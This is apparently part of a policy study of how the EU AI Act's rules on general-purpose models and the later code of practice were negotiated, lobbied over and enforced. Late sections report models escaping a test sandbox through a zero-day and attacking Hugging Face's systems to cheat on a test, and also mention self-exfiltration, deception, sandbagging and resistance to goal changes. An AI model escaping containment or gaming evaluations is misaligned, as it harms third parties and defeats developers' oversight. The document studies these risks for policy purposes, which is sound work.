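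The signatories included the heads of Siemens, Renault and the puzzle maker Ravensburger, the chief AI scientist of Meta, and all three founders of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that was two months old. Most of them ran companies that would use models rather than build them. The signatories listed testing before release among the "requirements that must be enforced". They objected mainly to writing detailed rules into the law, and wanted broad principles that a European body of experts would apply in dialogue with business.

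Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha wanted the AI Act to cover only applications, not the underlying models. Jonas Andrulis, who founded Aleph Alpha, said Europe did not need to regulate foundational technology "at all". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told TIME that regulating applications was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", by which he meant rules that would serve American companies.

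Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted twelve meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In August, Andrulis was a guest at a German cabinet retreat. The German Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists the company's first entry as 17 August. In Paris, Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until May 2022, later became a co-founder and adviser of Mistral. He helped organise the executives' letter, and in October he warned that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral. Stanislas Polu, who co-founded another Paris start-up and dined with Macron and Mistral representatives, wrote afterwards that he had suggested something one week and heard it announced "the next week".

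Microsoft had made the same request in March 2023, before Mistral was founded, when it asked the Commission to regulate risky applications instead of the technology behind them. OpenAI had argued along these lines even earlier, before it released ChatGPT. In June 2024, *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that Mistral had been negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. The overlap makes Mistral a less convincing symbol of European independence, though it does not prove that the two companies coordinated. Several Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to find out whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

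### The paper from France, Germany and Italy

On 18 November 2023 the three governments circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a two-page "non-paper", or informal negotiating document. They accepted the law as a whole and the regulation of general-purpose systems, meaning finished products that contain a model, but proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models themselves.

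The only mandatory element was a model card, a short public description of a model's capabilities and limits. It might include the number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and any red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules over an observation period without correcting the breaches, the EU could introduce a system of sanctions after assessing its impact.

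The governments argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, not from the underlying models. They also urged caution about "un-tested norms" and said that European companies should be able to emerge and carry Europe's "voice and values in the global race of AI". The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, put this last point more plainly: "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much." At the AI safety summit in Britain that month, his French counterpart, Bruno Le Maire, named Mistral as a promising company and said that "before regulating, we must innovate".

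The three also rejected tiers, even though tiers would have spared small European firms. According to The Decoder, they argued that if a code bound only the large providers, which were mostly American, customers might trust the smaller European ones less and buy elsewhere. This competitiveness argument, based on trust, worked against strict rules. For European models to look equally safe, every provider had to follow the same code, and that code would have to be light enough for a company of 22 people to follow.

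The Commission gave way quickly and on 19 November proposed two tiers, with only a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models. Officials at a meeting two days later expected negotiations to centre on this version. On the outcome scale, all the extra duties for the top tier had become voluntary. Parliament did not accept the Commission's version, and its negotiators had already walked out of one meeting over foundation models. Voss, who had resisted the high-risk label in March, now said that Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* shows that France, Germany and Italy were still withholding support from Spain, which chaired the Council, when ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December.

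The last trilogue opened on 6 December. By the next day, when the German Science Media Center (2023) held a press briefing, media were reporting an agreement on foundation models, while talks continued on other subjects such as facial recognition.

### The compromise in the final Act

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It places four basic duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI publishes such summaries for its models under Article 53 of the Act.

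Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack and theft. The Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice drafted later explains how companies can meet these duties.

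The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to cover large-scale effects on health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. One of its recitals, the non-binding paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, gives examples including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This was a considerable change from five years earlier, when the Commission's expert group cut its explanation of how alignment might fail. However, the final Act omits the word "corrigibility", which was in Parliament's text, and no article explicitly requires developers to test alignment.

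Legislators chose to identify models with systemic risk by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. Below the threshold, the Commission must make the case for adding a model, using criteria such as the number of users. The threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof to the developer at the point where computation makes dangerous abilities more likely. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act.

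Cédric O still disliked the idea of regulating computing power when he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. According to the transcript in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he said it made no sense if a company used that power to study clouds or recommend cat videos. He would rather have based the duties on risky uses or large numbers of users. He also said, incorrectly, that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation, when they only have to notify.

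The computation used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, but the developer knows it before release. The developer learns the number of users only afterwards, when someone who wants to build a weapon may already have a model that can help. Counting users works quite well, though, for biased output that reaches millions of people.

The Act exempts open-source models from the two documentation duties if the developer publishes the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The copyright duties still apply, and models with systemic risk get no exemption. This was more than Parliament had offered. Stability AI, a London image-model company, complained in its lobbying paper *Grassroots innovation in open models* that Parliament praised open-source components in its recitals but left models out of the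 binding exemption.

### Which models crossed the line

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system in the world to meet the threshold. This was roughly right, but Google's Gemini Ultra, announced on the day the final trilogue began, probably met it too. OpenAI and Google did not publish their training figures. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra. Its estimate for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is well below the threshold.

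For models with published sizes, a common rule of thumb gives a good approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). Training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about a twelfth of the threshold.

The European models were further below the 10^25 threshold. Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters, so Mistral would have needed to train it on some 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than a hundred times what Meta had used. Aleph Alpha's largest model, with 70 billion parameters, would have needed about 24 trillion. Mistral would also have escaped the documentation duties, because it had released its model under an open licence.

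Both companies were satisfied. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said the current version was "fine". The threshold was much narrower than the top tier under discussion in October, which by one estimate would have covered about ten providers, including Meta and Amazon.

The relief was temporary, because a fixed threshold covers more models as companies train larger ones. Mistral's Large 2, released in July 2024 with 123 billion parameters, would have crossed the threshold if trained on about 14 trillion tokens, a normal amount by then. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that Aleph Alpha, by contrast, had stopped developing frontier models and would not sign the code's section on systemic risk.

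Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) described Mistral in January 2025 as the only European company left that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, according to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), so the cost of complying with them can hardly explain why Mistral's European rivals had already dropped out. The prospect of regulation may still have put off some investors.

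### Whether warnings of catastrophe helped the incumbents

Some critics of the systemic-risk duties thought that talk of catastrophe benefited the largest AI companies. This criticism covers two claims from opposite political directions.

Mensch and O argued on economic grounds that regulation has a fixed cost, which a large company hardly notices and a small one cannot afford, so frightening governments into regulating protects whoever is already ahead. Mensch repeated this argument to the French inquiry in 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*) and accused an American competitor of "marketing of fear". He said Mistral had five people working on compliance, which was bearable for a company of its size but would scare a new founder. Those five were half a percent of Mistral's 1,000 employees at the time, but would have been almost a quarter of its staff when it had 22.

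Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted stricter rules, argued that the focus on existential risk gave technology companies access to politicians, let them make voluntary promises about a distant future, and distracted from harms such as discrimination.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) answered the economic claim a few days before the final trilogue. It judged that thirteen of the sixteen items a developer might have to disclose would have minimal cost, because developers already track things like computing power for their own business. The other three, which were data sources, a summary of the data, and risks with their mitigations, would have some cost. The center invited companies to say which items were expensive. However, its estimates left out legal staff, and Mensch and O complain most about the expense of lawyers and compliance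 officers.

Supporters of binding rules also argued that if developers did not pay the cost of compliance, the companies using their models would. A small company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot inspect it and has little power to demand information from OpenAI or Google. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, therefore wanted requirements on foundation models. Small European businesses were on both sides of the dispute, depending on whether they built models or bought them. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, added that tiered rules would let competitors to the large companies emerge without heavy restrictions.

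The lobbying record also fits poorly with the economic claim that duties on the most advanced models protect incumbents. Google asked negotiators in October 2023 to reject the top tier, and the lobby group Digitaleurope opposed tiers altogether. Microsoft did argue for rules that covered "only the most capable category of models", but that category was already under discussion, and Microsoft may just have wanted its smaller models exempted. The final threshold put the extra duties on one or two American companies and none on their European challengers. Mensch's point is stronger for a challenger about to cross the threshold.

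The Act's text gives some support to the claim that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out other concerns. Parliament's version would have required all developers of foundation models to assess risks to fundamental rights and the environment. Under the deal, only developers of models above the threshold had to assess risks, so the rules for models don't require a developer to assess a smaller model for bias against women. But the governments that fought Parliament's version did so in the name of innovation and European companies, not because they were preoccupied with catastrophe. The alternative under discussion in late November, a voluntary code for all developers, would not have restored the rights assessments either. Survey experiments have since tested more directly whether messages about catastrophic risk have this crowding-out effect.

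People could also want binding rules on models without believing in catastrophe. Luciano Floridi, who had reportedly threatened to leave the Commission's expert group over its passage on longer-term dangers, called for such rules in 2023. Other supporters included the AI Now Institute, which focuses on present harms; European artists' groups concerned about copyright; and the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about extreme risks, based his objection on "the European values of protecting the public".

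### What the sovereignty argument changed

The risk-assessment duty for ordinary foundation models is the clearest loss. Parliament proposed it in June 2023, and in December negotiators confined it to models with systemic risk, so it counts as weakened. The timing is consistent with the sovereignty and competitiveness frames having had an effect, because the executives' letter, the ministers' speeches and the three-government paper all fall between those dates. Officials also clearly took up the argument, since three governments put it into an official negotiating document and the Commission rewrote its proposal within a day. The threshold missed every European model, and open models, which Mistral released, received an exemption. One would expect this kind of relief from people protecting young European companies.

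But tiers were already under discussion in October, before the paper, and someone who cares only about safety could also favor a threshold based on computation. The open-source exemption is better evidence, because the Act's stated reason for it is that open models contribute to innovation and economic growth.

Lobbying seems to explain the loss of mandatory outside checks better than concerns about sovereignty do. Parliament wanted independent experts involved in evaluations, and the October plan included independent auditors, but the final Act lets developers carry out their own evaluations. Microsoft had asked for references to independent experts to be removed. In August 2023 the US government had suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent, and neither request had much to do with supporting European champions.

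Lobbying access could explain much of the rest. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials up to the autumn of 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had even closer access to their own governments and used it to make the sovereignty argument, so the public record can't show how much of their influence came from the argument and how much from their access.

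Macron was president both in May 2022, when France proposed regulating foundation models whatever their use, and in November 2023, when it opposed binding rules for them, so a change of party control does not explain the French position. A country that chairs the Council is supposed to look for compromise, so the 2022 text may not have been exactly what France wanted. Still, O told a New York audience that year that "we need more regulation", though he testified in 2026 that his positions had never changed. French governments had long talked about technological sovereignty, but in 2023 there was, for the first time, a French company with something to lose. The sovereignty argument could have justified controls on American models, but now it justified leaving models alone.

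### Why the duties on systemic risk survived

O told the inquiry that the Commission "woke up" after "Elon Musk's letter", apparently the March 2023 open letter, signed by Musk and many others, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cannot have prompted the first model rules, because the Council had adopted its version of them three months earlier. It more plausibly influenced the top tier that appeared in October, which was justified on the grounds that nobody fully understood the most capable models. By then, heads of government had also taken up the question. In late October President Biden ordered developers of very large American models to share safety test results with the US government, and in early November governments met in Britain to discuss the risks of the most advanced systems.

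These events weakened the most important part of the competitiveness argument, because American developers that had to test their largest models at home could not easily call a European testing duty a unique burden. The European rule still covered models trained with less computation, since Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations was ten times the EU's.

Parliament's power to refuse was probably more important. Members from the Greens to the centre-right had rejected a purely voluntary approach, and France, Germany and Italy could not easily wait for Parliament to give in. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. The three had well over that share but were one government short. They could have looked for a fourth, but the European elections were six months away, and without a deal the Act, which all three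 had said they wanted, might have been delayed until 2025.

The threshold then made it easy for them to give in. They had argued on behalf of Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and neither company had trained a model with anywhere near 10^25 operations. They had no reason, on sovereignty grounds, to protect OpenAI or Google from a testing duty. If a German company had already trained a model as large as GPT-4, the duty might well have been reduced to the voluntary code the Commission had proposed on 19 November.

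They also partly kept the form of regulation they had asked for. The Act leaves the details of the systemic-risk duties to a code of practice that companies help to write, although the duties themselves are binding and carry fines. Such a code could have entered the law without a sovereignty argument. *The EU AI Act* (Kutscher, 2025) describes a European practice, dating back to 1985, of leaving technical detail to private standards bodies, and a wider shift towards softer rules. But this left open, in December 2023, how much testing the developer of a model above the threshold would have to do, and for which dangers.

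## The EU code of practice for the most capable models

Legislators left the details of the AI Act's duties on systemic risk to a code of practice. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that EU product safety laws normally rely on technical standards for such details. No such standards existed for the most capable models, so the code was meant to be used until standards bodies had written some.

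Signing the code is voluntary. Developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those who don't must still comply and convince the Commission some other way. Signatories also get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, but the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model.

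### Who wrote the code and who could comment

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The office required all thirteen to have no financial interest in the outcome. The nine who wrote the safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament.

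Some ethicists in the Commission's 2018 expert group wanted no mention of losing control of AI. The AI Office later chose Bengio, one of the best-known believers in that danger, to lead a working group. This choice probably affected the code more than any argument about competitiveness did.

Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on the code on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They divided into four working groups and commented through surveys. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

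Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshop on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared, and the chairs later held more of these workshops. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that this gave developers privileged access, because civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak to the drafters. The drafters needed to know which measures were feasible, and only a handful of companies had ever tested a model of this size, but those companies also had an interest in calling measures infeasible.

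Readers can partly check developers' influence in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), because the drafters added notes on who had objected to what. For example, developers feared that sending the AI Office a safety report before release would turn into a system of official approval, so the drafters made the report due on the day of release.

### The list of systemic risks

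The first draft named six systemic risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists them as cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, explains that the drafters included automated research because it could greatly speed up AI development and make the results unpredictable.

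In the second draft, at the turn of the year, the drafters made automated research part of a risk they now called "loss of human oversight". They kept discrimination on the list, but only if it was illegal. In the third draft, in March 2025, they took discrimination off the compulsory list, and the four remaining risks are the ones in the final text of 10 July 2025.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) restores the term "loss of control" and defines it more fully, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes misalignment with human intent, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. This definition is very close to the "corrigibility" that Parliament had wanted in the Act and lost in the trilogue.

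A developer who signs the code must first describe scenarios in which people might lose control of the model. The developer then tests the model for the abilities and tendencies involved, using methods that reduce the chance of it deliberately underperforming, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Finally, the developer compares the results with risk tiers set in advance. One tier might be that a model can copy itself to an outside server without anyone noticing. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can already do.

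Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable, after allowing a margin of safety. They also accept the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. That places the burden of proof on the developer. The main weakness is that the developer also decides what counts as acceptable. The AI Office receives the developer's reasoning and can challenge it, but the code contains no common limit on acceptable risk.

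### Fundamental rights

Gilbert + Tobin wrote that the drafters "seesawed" over which risks counted as systemic. The final text lists five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. A developer must consider risks to these rights when listing possible risks, but may then conclude that none of them is systemic for its model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as setting out four risks that developers must always assess and expecting them to identify others themselves.

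In March 2025, several members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, in protest. They called it dangerous and undemocratic to use a code to narrow what legislators had agreed in a law. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process that spring because it saw no protection for reliable information. The critics had a good legal point, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights.

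The same definition also supports the drafters' decision to drop discrimination from the list. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, and a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a new one. The criteria in the second draft included how fast a harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a developer was in a position to assess it, but not the cost to European companies. The drafters therefore seem to have dropped discrimination because it fitted poorly into a chapter about extreme capabilities, which gives some support to the complaint that catastrophic risks crowd out everyday ones.

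Fundamental rights received more protection in the rules on incidents. The second draft would have had signatories concentrate on finding deaths, injuries, damage to property or the environment, and disrupted infrastructure, but not violations of fundamental rights. The final text requires signatories to report those violations too.

### Outside evaluation and incident reports

Outside evaluation caused the sharpest disagreement in the comments on the first draft. Some respondents wanted stricter rules, and others wanted outside evaluation to be voluntary. Developers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and that outside checks could be unnecessary and onerous.

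Under the second draft, a developer would need outside assessors for any risk where it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than those already on the market, or where it lacked the expertise to judge the risk. Developers could still disagree with the assessors' advice.

The final version requires outside evaluation by default, with two exceptions. The first is for a model about as safe as an earlier model that has already passed. To qualify, the developer must foresee no new way for the harm to occur, find that the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The second is for a developer who cannot find a qualified evaluator, even after a search such as a public call open for 20 working days. That developer must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

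Evaluators must be financially and managerially independent of the developer. After release, the developer must also give some of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days. The second draft suggested a waiting period of 60 days.

The code restored the outside checks that negotiators had dropped from the Act in 2023, though only for the largest models and for companies that sign. The drafters could hardly have restored them in the summer of 2025, when the Commission was cutting red tape, if competitiveness arguments had made outside checks look improper to EU officials.

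The rules on incidents also became firmer. The second draft repeated the Act's phrase "without undue delay". In the final text, the clock starts when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
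- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

Developers may file a first report based on a reasonable suspicion. They must keep their records for at least five years, up from one year in the second draft.

### What the drafters cut as simplification

The second draft contained 19 commitments on systemic risk, the third 16 and the final text 10. The drafters said they had streamlined and simplified the code in the third draft. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says the final version dropped some "highly prescriptive provisions", and Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes significant streamlining. Much of this involved merging commitments, which changed the numbering more than the duties, but four changes were more substantive.

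The first was the drafters' removal of the performance indicators in March 2025. Most were percentages, such as the share of identified risks for which a developer had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100 percent. Developers can easily satisfy such indicators with paperwork, so removing them probably reduced safety only slightly.

Protection for employees who report dangers was weakened more. The third draft included a separate promise by signatories not to retaliate against these employees. The final text drops that promise and lists not retaliating as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture". Employees still have their legal rights under EU whistleblower law.

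The requirements for security against theft became more flexible. The third draft set a minimum level taken from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation. The final text lets each developer define its own security goal, as long as the goal includes protection against certain attackers, such as a team of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

The last change lets a developer send the full safety report up to 15 working days after release, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives a shorter interim report at once. The drafters gave an openly commercial reason, "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model".

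| Duty | Second draft | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess loss of control | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory, with a fuller definition | Kept |
| Assess large-scale discrimination | Compulsory if illegal | Developer decides whether it is systemic | Weakened |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required for some risks | Default, with two exceptions | Kept, with tighter exceptions |
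| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 2 to 15 days | Strengthened |
| Protect employees who report risks | Separate commitment | Example of good practice | Weakened |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Due at release | Up to 15 working days later | Weakened |
| Meet numerical indicators | Provisional targets | None | Dropped |

The code includes a principle on supporting innovation, but it mostly means innovation in safety. If a developer finds a cheaper method that works at least as well, other companies should consider adopting it. Small companies may write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help, but they still have to test their models. Appeals to innovation usually win larger concessions than these. Few companies would have used an exemption from testing anyway, because hardly any small company can afford to train a model above the threshold.

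The timing supports only a limited role for competitiveness arguments. The third draft appeared a month after Vance's Paris speech, when the Commission was promising simplification everywhere. But the drafters had already admitted in the second draft that they had lacked time to make it consistent and easy to read, so they would have had to shorten it anyway. Of the changes, the late safety report is the most likely to have resulted from competitiveness arguments. Developers had complained about anything resembling approval before release, a late report addresses that complaint, and the drafters gave market access as their reason for allowing it.

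### Who signed, who refused and why

In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments, opposing adoption of the code as drafted. Bloomberg reported the letter later that month. The drafters had already removed the indicators, but they made most of the other cuts afterwards, so American pressure could have contributed to those. The final text still included loss of control and outside evaluation.

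The list of signatories that the European Commission (2025) published in August 2025 included Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Google signed the code, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm Europe's competitiveness. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the AI Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and objected especially to the copyright provisions.

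Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

These reasons show which duties the companies considered improper. xAI argued as bluntly as anyone that the code would harm innovation, but it directed that argument at the copyright chapter and accepted tests for loss of control. Compliance costs help explain this, because most of the large developers had already published safety frameworks with tiers and tests much like those in the code. Signing the safety chapter mostly committed them to show the AI Office what they said they were already doing. The copyright chapter threatened a much larger loss, because it could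 restrict their supply of training data.

Meta's refusal to sign shows the limits of a voluntary code. The company is still subject to the Act and must assess systemic risk, but it has not promised to use outside evaluators or meet the code's reporting deadlines. The AI Office would have to argue case by case that the Act itself requires them.

The shorter text also left questions for later. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret one of the ten commitments. The report deals with who inside a company is responsible for risk, and recommends a detailed checklist. Drafters who remove prescriptive wording to simplify a code may only leave the details to whoever has to apply it.

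### Enforcement and the attack on Hugging Face

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. It can fine a developer just for refusing to answer a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

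Euronews wrote in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) that the start of enforcement made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would evaluate the models had 36 people.

Days before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed an incident of the kind the safety chapter describes. Two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a zero-day, a software flaw with no fix yet, to reach the internet. They then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models did this to cheat on the test. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's systems.

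The models attacked Hugging Face to get a good score on a test, though nobody had told them to and no criminal was using them. Their developer wanted a fair result, so the attack was an alignment failure as well as a security breach, although the damage was far from catastrophic. The code already covered much of this. Its signatories promise to use isolated test environments for models that might escape, and to report a serious cyberattack within five days.

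It is still unclear whether the Act covered the attack, because the law generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times investigation described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Signatories of the code do recognise that they should manage risks during development too, but the code is a way of complying with the Act and can't easily create a duty where the Act has none. The exemption looks sensible when the concern is competitiveness or innovation, since research that never reaches a customer seems harmless, but it makes less sense for loss of control, where the danger can begin in the laboratory.

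In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A signatory's reports to the AI Office should already contain much of this. Developers have to explain the causes of serious incidents, and the code mentions disclosing when a model's reasoning is no longer easy for people to read. Either the incidents fell outside the reporting duty or the reports didn't give enough detail. Outsiders can't tell which, because most of the reports are confidential.

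Three organisations that work on AI safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, used the occasion to write to the EU's heads of government, together with two members of Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. They asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They added that these measures would benefit European companies.

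### How EU leaders spoke about AI in autumn 2026

Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) treated von der Leyen's September 2026 State of the Union speech as a pledge to curtail AI and found members of Parliament divided over it. Sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe.

The objection is only partly right, because the Act binds foreign companies that sell in the EU. But they can avoid it by keeping a model out of Europe, and European businesses would then lose access to it. Sam Altman made and withdrew a similar threat in 2023, and the threat is more serious now that more companies depend on these models.

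Axel Voss had resisted Parliament's strictest plans in early 2023, but in autumn 2026 he said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission worked too slowly for such a fast-moving technology. Voss belongs to the same party as von der Leyen, so the demand for firmer action did not come only from her opponents. He also complained that the Commission had neglected liability for harm caused by AI, and other members proposed adding it to the Act.

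Virkkunen defended the rules on economic grounds. She acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation in the name of innovation, but argued that good regulation builds the trust innovation depends on. The Commission had made nearly the same argument in its 2020 White Paper, but with everyday examples, whereas Virkkunen cited AI agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people.

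The trust argument is weaker in such cases, because most of the damage from an escape would fall on people other than the developer's customers. Virkkunen gave a stronger reason in November, when she warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and would probably happen again. This justifies protecting third parties whether or not customers care. She was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and the EU also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. President Trump had dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

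In November, the Financial Times reported a warning from EU officials, which Uuk also summarises, that fierce competition was pushing powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing. This warning is the clearest sign of a changed frame. In the usual competitiveness frame, the race is a fact and regulation slows Europe down. In the officials' frame, the race causes the danger, so the remedy is an agreement among the competitors. In Entman's terms, the officials had changed the cause they identified as well as the emphasis.

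Other evidence suggests that the incidents changed only the balance. At the AI Board's meeting of national officials on 18 November, the opening remarks were about innovation events and the strong interest in AI across Europe, and a review of technological developments came further down the agenda. In October, *AI Act*, the European Commission's web page on the law, still explained why Europe needs rules with the example of an applicant who can't find out whether a hiring decision was fair, rather than a model that breaks out of a test.

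The Commission's decisions had changed less than its language. According to the New York Times investigation, fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and helped to delay its high-risk rules. The investigation reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people in late September. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate more strictly, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

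## The 2025–2026 delay and simplification of the EU AI Act

In August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, on the date set in the AI Act. Most duties on high-risk systems were due to start the same day, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to December 2027. (In EU jargon, an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once.) Competitiveness arguments may have contributed to the delay, since the Commission proposed the omnibus as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive, but the technical standards that companies needed were also late.

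### What Draghi wrote about AI rules

Von der Leyen had asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, for a report on Europe's competitiveness. Collison's *Draghi on Europe* reprints a passage from the September 2024 report in which Draghi wrote that the EU's stance towards technology companies "hampers innovation". He counted around 100 laws focused on technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that many of these laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent harm that may never happen. In his view, only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and young ones may decide not to operate in Europe at all.

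Draghi's example from the AI Act was the computing threshold for systemic risk, which he said some state-of-the-art models already exceeded (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Draghi's European competitiveness report*). According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he praised the ambition behind the Act but feared that its complexity and its overlaps with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would hold back European industry. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes his recommendation to simplify the GDPR and remove the overlaps. He did not propose repealing the AI Act.

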